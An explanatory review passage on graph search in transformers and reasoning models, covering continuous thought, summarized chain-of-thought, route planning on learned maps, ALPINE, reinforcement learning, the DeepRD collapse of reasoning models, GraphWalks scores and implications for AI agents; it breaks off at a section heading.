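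The number of thoughts required is D, the diameter of the graph. Zhu and colleagues compare this with n² written steps, where n is the number of vertices, the best result they knew of for transformers of constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's count is quadratic in the length of the input, which is usually greater than n. Ma and Sojoudi's later construction narrows the gap considerably, since it needs at most 2(n − 1) written moves, and its vectors also grow in proportion to n. On a graph with 1,000 vertices and a diameter of 10, continuous thought takes 10 steps and a written DFS takes up to 1,998. On a single long chain, the two take about the same number. The written search also produces a path, whereas the final thought only shows which vertices are reachable.

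In experiments on problems with solutions of three or four steps, a two-layer model with continuous thoughts almost always identified which of two vertices was reachable. With written steps, a two-layer model was right about 75% of the time and a 12-layer model 83%, where guessing gives 50%. But the written steps used in training apparently showed only the correct path, not the search. That kind of training text worked worst on bridge graphs, so the comparison is weak evidence about written DFS.

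The trained vectors partly matched the theory. At the first step, edges leaving vertices the search had reached received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth step, those averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while edges on the correct path received 2.23. The model seems to begin with a broad search and then concentrate on promising routes. A version trained to predict random vertices at the edge of the search developed a similar preference and was just as accurate, so the preference wasn't simply an imitation of the correct paths in the training data.

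### Searches longer than the context

Long written searches eventually exceed the amount of text a model can read back. One remedy is for the model to summarize its progress at intervals and continue from the summary alone. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) prove in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that the text the model must keep in view then grows with the search's memory needs rather than its running time. The total number of written tokens stays roughly the same.

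This method saves little for DFS on an explicit graph, because the summary has to list the visited vertices and the full trace is at most about twice as long as that list. The method is useful when a search is far longer than the list of things it has to remember, as in sudoku, where a solver may try millions of combinations but only has to remember the current grid and the untried alternatives.

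Brösamle and Eckstein trained transformers to imitate a depth-first sudoku solver. Six layers were enough with summaries after every 512 tokens of work. Without summaries, a model of the same size became unreliable on long searches, even at lengths covered in training. Adding two layers fixed this, while doubling the numerical precision made no difference.

A larger model that used summaries was trained on puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens to solve without them, and it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which take between one and nine million tokens. A sudoku grid always has 81 cells, so each stretch between summaries looked much like those in training, however long the search. This doesn't hold for larger graphs, because the list of visited vertices grows with the graph.

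## Longer routes on maps learned in training

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that a transformer can plan shortest routes on a map stored in its weights, even if it has never practised planning on that map. The same model failed more often on routes longer than those in training. The prompt gives only a start and a goal, so the model has to recall the map as well as choose a route. Related experiments show that what a model stores about a graph depends on the training examples, the training method and the shape of the graph.

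### Learning the map, then the routes

The model has eight layers with eight attention heads each. The maps are grids with some edges missing, and every vertex on every map has its own token. Training has two stages:

1. The model reads ten million random walks on all the maps, which teach it where the edges are. The walks are much longer than any route in the second stage.
2. It then learns shortest paths on a single map of 50 × 40 vertices. Each example names the start and the goal and lists the moves as compass directions, such as "E S E E". The longest of these routes has 20 moves.

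After the first stage, the model produced valid routes but never a shortest one, and its routes were roughly 14 times as long as necessary. Any skill at finding short routes must therefore come from the second stage. The model writes no reasoning before its answer, although it uses a separate forward pass for each move.

One test uses three other maps, which differ from the training map in size and in which edges are missing. The model was already trained on random walks on these maps, so they are new only for planning. The other test requires routes of more than 20 moves on the training map and the new ones. Only a shortest path counts as correct.

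On new maps, the model got more than 90% of routes right when they were no longer than those in training. Its success rate fell to 77.4% on longer routes of 21 to 30 moves and to 53.0% on routes of 31 to 40. The decline was nearly the same on the training map, so unfamiliar maps can't be the cause.

The model may succeed on new maps because it tracks the remaining distance to the goal. Tong and colleagues trained a small network to read this distance, in ten classes, from the model's internal vectors on the training map. On a different map, the network was right 36% of the time at the lowest layer and 86% at the best one. A rule such as "move to a neighbour closer to the goal" would work on any map whose distances the model knows. The test shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. It also covered only distances up to 20, so the model may have no usable representation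 of a goal 35 moves away.

*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports the opposite, that new structures are harder than new lengths. The random walks may explain part of the difference, since the map model had already learned the structure of the new maps from them.

### When both halves work but the whole route fails

Long routes could fail because they are more likely to contain a difficult stretch. They could also fail because the model cannot reliably join stretches that it can handle separately, which Tong and colleagues call recursive instability. To find out which, they split each long route into two halves of at most 20 moves and asked the model for each half separately. The success rate on whole routes is then

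P(whole) = P(whole | both halves) · P(both halves) + P(whole, but not both halves)

| | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route right | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| A single half right | 0.920 | 0.893 |
| Both halves right | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Whole route right, given that both halves are | 0.811 | 0.589 |
| Whole route right, but not both halves | 0.082 | 0.061 |

For the longer group, this gives 0.589 × 0.796 + 0.061 = 0.530. The model could solve both halves of about 80% of these routes but failed on the whole route in 41% of those cases.

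Harder halves explain only a small part of the decline. For the shorter group, the calculated success rate is 0.811 × 0.846 + 0.082 = 0.768, slightly below the measured 0.774. If only the success rate on both halves fell to 0.796, this rate would be 0.728. If only the success rate on whole routes with two solvable halves fell to 0.589, it would be 0.580.

The calculation doesn't show what goes wrong when the model attempts the whole route. The two half-questions also help the model by naming a vertex in the middle of a shortest path. With the whole question, the model has to work out the direction itself. It may be able to join the halves but fail to find a good midpoint.

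The kinds of error also change with length. On routes of 10 to 20 moves, 80% of the errors were valid routes that were longer than necessary, and the rest didn't reach the goal. On routes of 40 to 50 moves, 45% were too long, 49% missed the goal and 6% included a move along a missing edge. Since the model writes directions rather than vertices, it has to work out its position from the starting vertex and its moves so far. If it often got its position wrong, we would expect more moves along missing edges. Accepting any valid route to the goal raised the scores, but they still fell substantially with length.

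Looped transformers offer more direct evidence of how a long computation can break down. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) found that longer prompts damaged an internal state that the model updates in each loop. Replacing this state with one from a shorter prompt at the same loop restored the model's ability to carry out individual steps. The models it studied didn't reliably repair the damage, so errors persisted through the rest of the computation. Something similar may happen in the map model, but nobody has tried the same replacement there.

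### Which routes to practise

Tong and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of training examples, training on many questions with one answer each works better than training on fewer questions with several shortest paths each. When the number of examples was small, the model reached 94% on new maps with one answer per question, but only 82% with fewer questions and 32 answers each. Beyond a certain point, even hundreds of thousands of additional questions hardly helped.

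The choice of training questions also matters. Tong and colleagues varied the share of the map's vertices that appeared in training and the number of destinations paired with each start. With 4% of the vertices, adding destinations raised success on new maps from 0.08 to at most 0.29. With 32%, success rose from 0.47 to 0.91. Training on many vertices with one destination each still gave 0.78, so a greater variety of vertices can partly make up for a lack of variety in destinations, but not the other way round.

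A test on mathematical word problems gave similar results. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 worked solutions to problems about gains. Accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.82 when the problems covered as many combinations of arithmetic operations as possible. It reached 0.74 with more problems per combination, and 0.72 with ten solutions to each of fewer problems. These results come from one model and a small data set, so they support the general pattern more than the exact size of each improvement.

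None of this prevents the decline on longer routes, but adding a few longer examples to the training set helps. Adding routes of 32 and 34 moves raised success on 30-move routes to nearly 90%, although the added routes made up only about 1% of the data. Routes of 22 and 24 moves helped little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and routes of 80 moves made performance worse.

Once the training set includes routes of 34 moves, a 30-move route no longer exceeds the lengths seen in training. The improvement therefore shows that the model's range can be extended with little extra training, but it remains unclear whether the model also does better at 40 or 50 moves. The small search transformer of Saparov and colleagues had a similar limit. After training on lookaheads of up to 12, it did well at 14 but not much further.

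### What next-token training stores about a graph

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, studied what a model learns about a single directed graph from example paths. Each training example names the start and the goal and then lists the vertices on a path between them. In their simplified one-layer transformer, the score of a candidate next vertex k is

M[i, k] + V[t, k]

where i is the current vertex and t the goal. The matrix M learns which edges exist, and V learns which vertices lead to which goals. If both were complete, the model could always pick a neighbour from which the goal is reachable.

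V is still incomplete because it learns that k leads to t only if k appears after the start of a training path to t. Suppose the training paths are 1→2→3 and 3→4→5, and the task is to find a path from 1 to 5. M favours vertex 2, the only one with an edge from 1. V favours 4 and 5 because they come after the start of the training path to 5. Vertex 2 also leads to 5, but V doesn't learn this because no training path contains both.

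Further training on the same paths makes the problem worse. Wang and colleagues prove that if the data contain paths to t but k is never the next node on any of them, every training step lowers V[t, k], even if k leads to t.

Experiments with ordinary transformers were consistent with this analysis. In trained one-layer models, the weights for true but unobserved connections were almost the same as those for pairs with no connection at all. Accuracy was usually much lower when a path had to combine several segments from different training examples, even with six layers and six heads. Vector width mattered more than depth. Models with a width of 120 did well on graphs of 100 vertices but worse on larger ones, and adding layers helped only slightly.

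*ALPINE* calls this a fundamental limitation of current transformer architectures, but attributes it to the training objective. Next-token training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its examples, and inferring unseen connections doesn't reduce the error on those examples. A different objective or different data could therefore remove the limitation without changing the architecture.

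### Reinforcement learning against more supervised training

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own paths and receives a reward for good ones, instead of imitating given answers. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of reinforcement learning with continued supervised training.

In policy gradient, the most common version of reinforcement learning, the reward raises the probability of the whole path. Wang and colleagues prove that if a correct path earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, this amounts to supervised training on the correct paths the model has just generated. Any advantage must come from finding correct paths missing from the original data.

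The test used a random graph of 100 vertices. The training set included only about 20% of the connected start-goal pairs, and the supervised data contained ten random paths for each. On the remaining pairs, continued supervised training steadily lowered accuracy, while policy gradient raised it. But under policy gradient the model eventually produced only one path for each pair, and accuracy on new pairs then began to fall. A penalty for moving away from the original model preserved variety but lowered training accuracy.

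Q-learning instead teaches the model a value for every possible next move, equal to the immediate reward plus the value of the best move after it. When the only reward was for a correct complete path, accuracy fell to nearly zero. It worked much better when the model earned a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for every move along a missing edge. If training keeps trying every possible move, the value of moving from i to k on the way to another vertex t approaches

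A[i, k] + R[t, k] − 1

where A[i, k] is 1 if the edge exists and R[t, k] is 1 if k leads to t. The value is 1 for a good move, 0 if only one condition holds and −1 if neither does. R covers all true connections, including those that no single training path shows, so this method can learn what next-token training leaves out. It was clearly more accurate on new pairs than policy gradient, and it preserved the variety of paths. However, it needs a checker that knows every edge of the graph, which is easy to provide for a puzzle but often not for a real task.

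Tong and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the grid maps, using a policy-gradient method with a reward of 1 for a shortest path and 0 otherwise. They started from models at various points in supervised training. On new maps, none of the resulting models outperformed the fully trained supervised model. On longer routes, repeated supervised training first improved performance and then made it much worse. Reinforcement learning stayed stable for about 20 passes through the data but never scored higher than the best supervised model.

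The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In both, too much supervised training does harm and reinforcement learning is more stable. Tong and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with the best supervised model, whereas Wang and colleagues continue supervised training past the point where it helps. The grid maps also had plenty of optimal examples, so exploration had less to add. Exploration mostly produces new answers to old questions, which Tong and colleagues had already found less useful than new questions.

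The experiments don't rule out that reinforcement learning on longer routes could extend a model's range. The runs reused the supervised training set, so the model was never rewarded for a route of more than 20 moves.

Sampling more answers didn't fix the problem either. Tong and colleagues drew ten routes per question and took either the most common or the shortest. This could raise the success rate, but the rate still fell in much the same way as routes got longer. Even with the shortest of ten routes, the model trained with reinforcement learning did only about as well as the supervised model with a single answer. This fits the loss of variety that Wang and colleagues observed, since ten samples help little if they are nearly identical.

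### Distances that no example contains

The matrices in *ALPINE* suggest that a model stores a graph as a list of separate facts. In the large star graphs described earlier, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a different kind of storage. They distinguish two ways to score vertex v as the neighbour of vertex u:

- In associative memory, the score is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). The vectors Φ are arbitrary labels, and the matrix W is a table of edges.
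- In geometric memory, the score is simply Φ(u)·Φ(v). The vectors themselves are arranged so that vertices a few edges apart are also close together.

Finding the first step towards the end of a ten-edge arm takes ten look-ups in a row with an edge table, but only the single comparison described earlier with the geometric arrangement.

This arrangement appeared even when the models trained only on single edges. After further training on the first step of some paths, they could predict the first step of others. When the experimenters froze the vertex vectors at random values, so the models could store the edges only as a table, the models failed.

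It is unclear why training produces the geometry. On small graphs, an edge table formed in as few as two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. The geometry is also not much more compact, since the edge table is at most about twice as complex for sparse graphs such as stars. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the geometry to training's tendency to favour the broad structure of a graph over its details, but they show this only for a much simpler model.

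They suspect that the models in *ALPINE* failed to combine segments because their training included only paths, never separate edges. This is plausible but untested. Their own models succeeded on large stars only when training showed every edge in both directions, and they tested only stars and related trees. Geometric memory is also approximate, so a model could infer connections that don't exist.

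### Grids, separate chains and the effect of scale

Roy and Saparov trained models on pairs of vertices, each labeled by whether the first leads to the second. Many of these pairs are several edges apart, so the training data includes far more than the edges. They tested the models on a few dozen withheld pairs and their reversals. Larger models did better on grids but not on separate chains.

On two-dimensional grids of 100 vertices, the models came close to 100% accuracy. With the same number of vertices in ten separate chains, accuracy stayed near 80%, even when the vectors grew from 32 to 1,024 entries. Accuracy also fell as the number of chains or the dimension of the grid increased.

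Larger graphs helped more than larger models. With ten chains, accuracy was about 60% for 50 vertices but close to 100% for 200 or more. Transformers can therefore learn graphs with many separate parts if each part is large enough. The small graphs also put the model at a disadvantage because ten chains of five vertices contain only 60 connected pairs more than one edge apart, and the test set removed a substantial share of them from training. With 800 vertices there are 30,810 such pairs, so a test set of the same size removed almost none of them.

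Roy and Saparov say the difference arises because comparing coordinates is enough to determine connectivity on a grid, and argue that separate chains have no equally simple test. However, comparing two coordinates also works for chains, although one coordinate is not enough. With chains of at most ten vertices, vertex i of chain c can have the coordinates (10c + i, i − 10c). Both coordinates increase along the edges of a chain. Between two chains, one coordinate always increases while the other decreases, so the comparison correctly shows no connection. The difficulty must therefore lie in learning this test from few examples.

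In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained one-layer transformers on separate chains of 30 vertices and tested them on pairs of vertices farther apart than any in training. When the models answered directly, accuracy fell roughly with the square of the number of chains. When they first listed all the vertices on the goal's chain, accuracy stayed high regardless of the number of chains.

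Writing out the chain has a drawback when chains are long. To keep training accuracy high when chains doubled in length, the direct model needed vectors about twice as wide, while the model that wrote out the chain needed vectors about four times as wide. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned language models on logical proofs and tested them on longer ones. Writing out proofs helped on varied problems with short proofs. On the problems with the longest proofs, direct answers were up to 50 percentage points more accurate, and a major reason was that the models writing proofs often never reached an answer.

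## Reasoning models on large graphs in the prompt

Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. They can search much larger graphs than ordinary language models, but Rameshkumar and colleagues found that the accuracy of those released in the first half of 2025 collapsed at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, often because a model overlooked edges in the prompt. Models from 2026 read far longer edge lists with few mistakes. However, GraphWalks, the graph test for which developers have published these models' scores, doesn't measure lookahead, so it can't show the lookahead at which their accuracy now collapses.

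### Near-perfect scores on an easy benchmark

The hard portion of NLGraph contains 7,770 random graphs. In the original study, Wang, Feng and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 only whether a path exists. Rameshkumar and colleagues gave newer models the harder task of writing out the whole path.

| Model | Required answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, with the best prompting method | Yes or no | 83% |
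| GPT-4o | Full path | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Full path | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | Full path | 96% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | Full path | 99% |

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so most of the difference between those two probably comes from the reasoning training.

Even the smallest of these graphs has about 98 edges on average, but the typical path has fewer than two, as explained in the first section. A model therefore often only has to find one vertex that is connected to both the start and the goal. A score of 99% shows that o3-mini can reliably read a list of about a hundred edges, but provides little evidence about its ability to do deep search.

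### Searches of up to 800 steps

To test deeper search, Rameshkumar and colleagues created the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD), which has 2,220 problems. The lookahead L ranges from 2 to 800, and the number of branches at the start, b, is 2, 4, 8 or 16. They adapted the generator that Saparov and colleagues used for their balanced training graphs. The new version undoes any addition that would shorten the lookahead, and it keeps a graph only if exactly one path leads from the start to the goal.

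The branches alone contain about b·L edges, which is 200 for two branches and a lookahead of 100, but 12,800 for the largest problems.

Every model's accuracy fell abruptly to zero as the lookahead grew, and it fell sooner when there were more branches. The drop came at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200 for R1 and o3-mini, and at shorter lookaheads for V3 and GPT-4o. The larger reasoning model o3 was too expensive to test in full. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it found 10% of paths when there were two branches and none when there were more.

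Each combination of L and b had only ten problems, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure. The instructions may also have put V3 and GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because they required every model to begin its answer to a yes-or-no question with "yes" or "no". V3 and GPT-4o therefore had to answer before writing out any of their search, whereas a reasoning model writes its chain of thought first.

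Accuracy can collapse abruptly even if a model uses the same method on easy and hard problems, because small errors can compound over a long search, as in the criticism of next-token prediction described earlier. A model that gets 1% of its look-ups wrong completes 10 in a row 90% of the time, 100 in a row 37% of the time and 400 in a row only 2% of the time. On a test with lookaheads from 2 to 800, this decline looks abrupt, although the error rate per look-up is constant. Reducing that rate to 0.1% would raise success at 400 look-ups to 67%. On this simple account, more reliable models would still collapse, but at longer lookaheads. The calculation ignores real models' ability to check their work and correct mistakes.

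### Long chains without a choice

Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested chains of 2 to 1,536 edges with no branches. On a chain, the model only has to find the edge that begins with the current vertex, write down where it leads, and repeat. The models did much better than with two branches, but their accuracy still dropped quickly on long chains.

When the edges were listed in path order, all models were nearly perfect. They could then copy the path from the prompt instead of looking for each edge in a shuffled list. The models can therefore write long paths, and they fail on chains because of the long series of exact look-ups.

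This probably also explains much of the collapse on branching graphs. A model that chose one of two branches at random and followed it without mistakes would find the right path half the time. Accuracy near zero means the models usually failed to follow the right branch to its end, or wrongly answered that there was no path.

Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models lack reasoning ability that generalizes. The chain results support a narrower conclusion, since following a chain requires no planning. A model that can't reliably follow a chain can't search deep graphs step by step either, but it may fail because it misreads the graph or loses track of its steps, rather than because its strategy is poor.

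### Token limits and *The Illusion of Thinking*

A dispute over similar failures had begun earlier in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzles of increasing complexity, some of which need a number of steps that grows exponentially. Lawsen replied that the comparison was unfair because a model can reach its token limit before it has room to work through the problem. The puzzles are also simple to describe, and reasoning models can write programs that solve them.

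DeepRD avoids the exponential growth, since a standard search takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Rameshkumar and colleagues give four further reasons to think that token limits didn't cause the collapse:

- The interface reports why each response ended. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their length limits, although V3 and GPT-4o sometimes did.
- The number of tokens the models wrote rose at first, peaked at medium lookaheads and then fell as the problems got harder.
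- Responses to hard problems mentioned edges from the very beginning of the prompt, so the service had apparently not cut the prompt short.
- The models could handle long chains when the edges were in order.

The first reason is the most direct. The last is weaker because it shows only that the models had room for the answer, not for the search. Copying an ordered chain takes much less reasoning than tracing a shuffled one.

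A rough estimate also suggests that the model had enough tokens to solve the problems at which accuracy began to collapse. If each look-up takes 20 tokens, tracing two branches of 200 edges takes about 8,000 tokens. Tracing 16 branches of 800 edges the same way would take about 256,000, so token limits could matter for the largest problems. The service rejected some of these because they needed too many tokens, and the accuracy figures exclude them.

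The falling token count suggests that the models stopped searching before they ran out of tokens. Training may have taught them to keep their reasoning short, or they may have reached a false conclusion early and stopped there. Only the second explanation has direct support, which comes from R1's written reasoning.

### Overlooked and invented edges

OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of o3 and o3-mini, but DeepSeek releases R1's. Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning on a sample of graphs with a lookahead of at least 300. In 20 cases R1 had answered that there was no path, and in another 20 it had given a wrong path. The table shows the number of cases with each type of error, and one response can contain several types.

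| Error | "No path" (20 cases) | Wrong path (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked an edge partway along a branch | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked an edge that leaves the start | 5 | 3 |
| Invented an edge | 2 | 16 |

In one case, R1 wrote that the edge from 860 to 227 "is not listed", although it was. A single oversight like this makes the correct branch look like a dead end. R1 then searched the other branches correctly and concluded that no path existed. Each later step was consistent with the earlier ones, so nothing in the search revealed the mistake. Overlooking an edge on a wrong branch does no harm, since that branch doesn't lead to the goal.

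Invented edges were the most common error behind wrong paths. In 11 of those 20 cases, R1 had also overlooked an edge partway along. It missed the correct branch, then used a nonexistent edge to get from a wrong branch to the goal.

The form of the question may have made the first kind of failure more likely. The goal was always reachable, but the question was whether a path existed, so "no path" seemed an acceptable answer. If the prompt had stated that a path existed, running out of branches would have indicated a mistake, and R1 could have gone back to look for the missing edge.

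In the published excerpts, R1 searches forward from the start, which means tracing up to b branches. Searching back from the goal would avoid most of that work, as on star graphs, but it would still need about L correct look-ups in a row.

### Proof steps and the guessing floor

Rameshkumar and colleagues turned the same graphs into logic problems about people with invented properties, as described in the first section. Accuracy collapsed at much smaller lookaheads, around 16 to 32, even though the model only had to name the next step of the proof, which should be easier than writing the whole path.

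The rules were written as ordinary sentences in eight different phrasings. Some put the condition first ("If someone is A, they are B") and others put the conclusion first ("B is true if A is true"). The varied wording and the longer prompts may both have made it harder to find the next rule, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Accuracy on this task doesn't fall to zero, because a model can guess among the b properties that follow directly from the starting fact. It levelled off at about 50% with two branches and about 25% with four, as one would expect from guessing without any search. Even o3 scored at about chance level at lookaheads of 300 and 512, although it generated many tokens.

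The guessing floor can make a weaker model look stronger. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy of the models tested, but it wrote fewer than ten tokens per answer on average, and Rameshkumar and colleagues suspect it guessed more often than the others. V3 wrote long justifications, which may have made it less likely to guess. A model that tries to search and makes a mistake can give an answer that isn't among the b candidates, and so score below a model that just guesses one of them.

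Another experiment used real mathematical proofs from a collection called NaturalProofs. The experimenters changed one line of a proof, for example by replacing "closed interval" with "open interval", and asked the models whether the proof was correct and where the error was. Accuracy dropped sharply on long proofs. It also dropped when the proofs were unchanged and the right answer was "no error". A longer proof gives a model more chances to raise a false alarm, and the collection contains mistakes of its own. The results support the claim that length reduces accuracy, but they are weak evidence about search, since checking a given proof doesn't require choosing between alternatives.

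### How deep real graphs and proofs are

Most real graphs require much less lookahead than the hard DeepRD problems. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated the lookahead between pairs of vertices in several large collections, including knowledge graphs, citation networks and networks of biological interactions. A lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile both in ogbl-wikikg2, a knowledge graph based on Wikidata, and in the combined results for 24 other data sets. Only about one pair in a hundred would therefore be in the range where the 2025 models collapsed.

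One such case is a constructed question about asteroids that would take 177 steps in another version of Wikidata. But people rarely ask for the connection between two random vertices, such as two asteroids, so the share of deep problems in actual use could be much smaller than 1%.

Lookahead also measures only part of the difficulty. In every collection, the 75th percentile for outgoing edges per vertex is seven, but some vertices have thousands, while DeepRD problems have at most 16 branches. A search only three steps deep could therefore involve far more edges than any DeepRD problem, and a graph with millions of edges wouldn't fit into a prompt.

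Proofs seem closer to the limit. Rameshkumar and colleagues treat the number of lines in a proof as equivalent to its lookahead, because a mathematician could continue in endlessly many wrong directions at most steps. Half of the proofs in NaturalProofs have more than about 16 lines, and a quarter have more than about 32. The models' accuracy on invented proofs collapsed at these lookaheads. However, exhaustive search could not rule out endlessly many directions, so a successful prover must be choosing promising steps in some other way.

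Later results show how loose this comparison is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in each of four attempts, without tools. Olympiad solutions can run to dozens of lines. A model can use mathematical knowledge to choose which steps to try, but the invented words in DeepRD remove every such clue. The length at which a model collapses on invented proofs is therefore not a limit on the length of real proofs it can write.

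Rameshkumar and colleagues also suggest that the models fail on problems more complex than those typical of their training data. The models collapse at depths that are rare in real data, which fits this idea. But neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek has published enough detail about these models' training data to check it, and a constant rate of look-up errors would also produce a collapse.

### GraphWalks

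The models in the DeepRD experiments are now well over a year old. More recent evidence comes from GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025 for models that accept very long prompts. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, each prompt is filled with a directed graph whose vertices are named with hexadecimal codes. In one task, called BFS, the model lists the vertices that a breadth-first search from a given vertex reaches at depth N. In the other, called parents, it lists the vertices with an edge into a given vertex.

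The score, called F1, compares the model's list A with the correct list T:

F1 = 2 · (number of vertices in both lists) / (length of A + length of T)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect list and 0 if no listed vertex is right. In a star with the arms 0→1→2→3 and 0→4→5→6, the vertices exactly two steps from 0 are 2 and 5. If the model overlooks the edge 4→5 and lists only vertex 2, it scores 2 · 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.67. In DeepRD, overlooking an edge on the path to the goal would make the whole answer wrong.

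Anthropic reports these scores as percentages, for prompts of up to 256,000 tokens and for prompts of up to about a million. The Claude results are averages over five trials.

| Task and prompt length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS, 256,000 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| BFS, 1 million | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |
| Parents, 256,000 | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
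| Parents, 1 million | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |

On the shorter parents problems, Mythos 5 missed a single vertex in each of four trials, always on the same problem, and made no mistakes in the fifth. These prompts are far longer than the DeepRD prompts on which R1 overlooked edges, so models have become much better at finding edges in a long list.

The parents task takes one step, while the BFS task chains steps, so the difference between the two scores gives a rough estimate of how much chaining lowers performance. For Mythos 5, the difference is about 9 points on the shorter prompts and 18 on the longer ones. GPT-5.5 scores only 58.5 on the longer parents problems, so much of its low BFS score probably comes from trouble finding edges.

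The comparison between companies is less certain than it looks in the table, because Anthropic took the GPT-5.5 figures from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) but changed the test for its own models in two ways. First, Anthropic asks for the vertices at exactly depth N, because the original wording could also mean all vertices up to depth N. In the star example, a model that read the question the second way would list 1, 4, 2 and 5 and score 0.67. Second, Anthropic gives full marks for a correct empty list, which the original formula scores as zero. Some of GPT-5.5's deficit on the BFS task may therefore come from the wording and scoring.

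### What GraphWalks leaves out

Anthropic calls the depth of the BFS task N but doesn't state its values. They are probably far below the hundreds of steps in DeepRD, unless the graphs consist mainly of long chains. If the number of newly reached vertices doubled at every step, it would exceed a million after 20 steps, more than a million-token prompt could list.

The larger difference is that GraphWalks has no goal. The model never has to decide which first step is right, so the task has no lookahead in the sense used here. It tests whether the model can keep track of every vertex it has reached across a long prompt. A model could do this well for a few steps and still fail on a path of 300 steps.

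An average F1 score also doesn't show how often an answer is completely right. A score of 91.1 could mean that 91% of the lists are perfect and the rest score zero, or that every list omits about one vertex in six but contains no wrong ones. Such omissions would make a deep search fail, because the model would soon lose the branch that leads to the goal.

The GraphWalks results are therefore consistent with the collapse on DeepRD. They suggest that one of the main causes of that collapse, overlooked edges, has become much rarer. By the earlier estimate, a lower error rate should extend the range of reliable search roughly in proportion, but the published scores aren't enough to calculate how far.

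### Newer models and other tests

Developers have since turned to other tests of long prompts. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) both use ProgramBench, which gives a model a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to write source code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic considers the test closer to practical work. But a model can fail for many reasons besides poor search, so the scores can't replace results on explicit graphs.

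In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement likewise reported only a retrieval test for long prompts, called MRCR. In the version used, the model has to reproduce the right one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. Astra scored 100.0% on prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on prompts of up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

Astra should therefore be better than earlier OpenAI models at finding a given edge in a long list. It can also follow ten chained look-ups without writing anything down, so it may need fewer written steps for the same search. Both abilities would help on DeepRD. But MRCR requires no chain of look-ups, and a chain of ten is short next to the searches on which R1 and o3-mini failed. Measuring how far the point of collapse has moved would require testing models on shuffled graphs with lookaheads in the hundreds,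 without letting them run a search program.

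## What graph search results imply for AI agents

AI agents can plan well even though the transformers they are built on search only a few steps ahead in graph experiments. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result before choosing the next one. In 2026, the best language models solved at least as many hard planning problems as specialised programs, and agents completed software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. Planning means finding a path among possible states, so a model's limited search could limit an agent's planning. It does not imply that the agent plans poorly, mainly because an agent can search better than the model inside it.

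### From graphs to agents

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Planning is path finding among states.
- Transformers search only shallowly.
- An agent searches no deeper than its transformer.
- Therefore agents plan poorly.

In classical planning, the branch of AI that studies planning formally, planning is path finding almost by definition, because a valid plan is a path through a graph whose vertices are states and whose edges are actions. A state is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it changes. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the final state satisfies the goal.

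The graph of states an agent must search is usually far too large to write down. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing any light on a 5 × 5 grid switches that light and its neighbours on or off, and the goal is to turn everything off. The grid has 2²⁵ states, or about 34 million, each with 25 outgoing edges. A model has to work out these edges from the rules, which is harder than reading them from a list.

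The rules also give the graph a regular structure, which can make the task much easier. In Lights Out, the order of the presses doesn't matter and pressing a light twice has no effect, so the puzzle can be solved as 25 linear equations, without search. Star graphs with shuffled vertex numbers are designed to lack this kind of structure.

The claim that transformers search only shallowly holds for a single forward pass in models trained on one fixed lookahead. Training on a mix of problems and writing out reasoning both let models search deeper, although the accuracy of early 2025 reasoning models still collapsed at lookaheads of 100 to 200.

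An agent can search deeper than its transformer can, because it gets feedback after every action and can explore instead of looking ahead. If it starts at the centre of a star with two arms of length 100 and its goal is at the end of one, the worst case is that it walks down the wrong arm, comes back and walks down the other. That takes 300 moves and no lookahead, and the agent only has to remember where it has been. An agent that can run code has an even easier option, since a ten-line program can search the largest graphs in DeepRD almost instantly.

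### Classical planning problems

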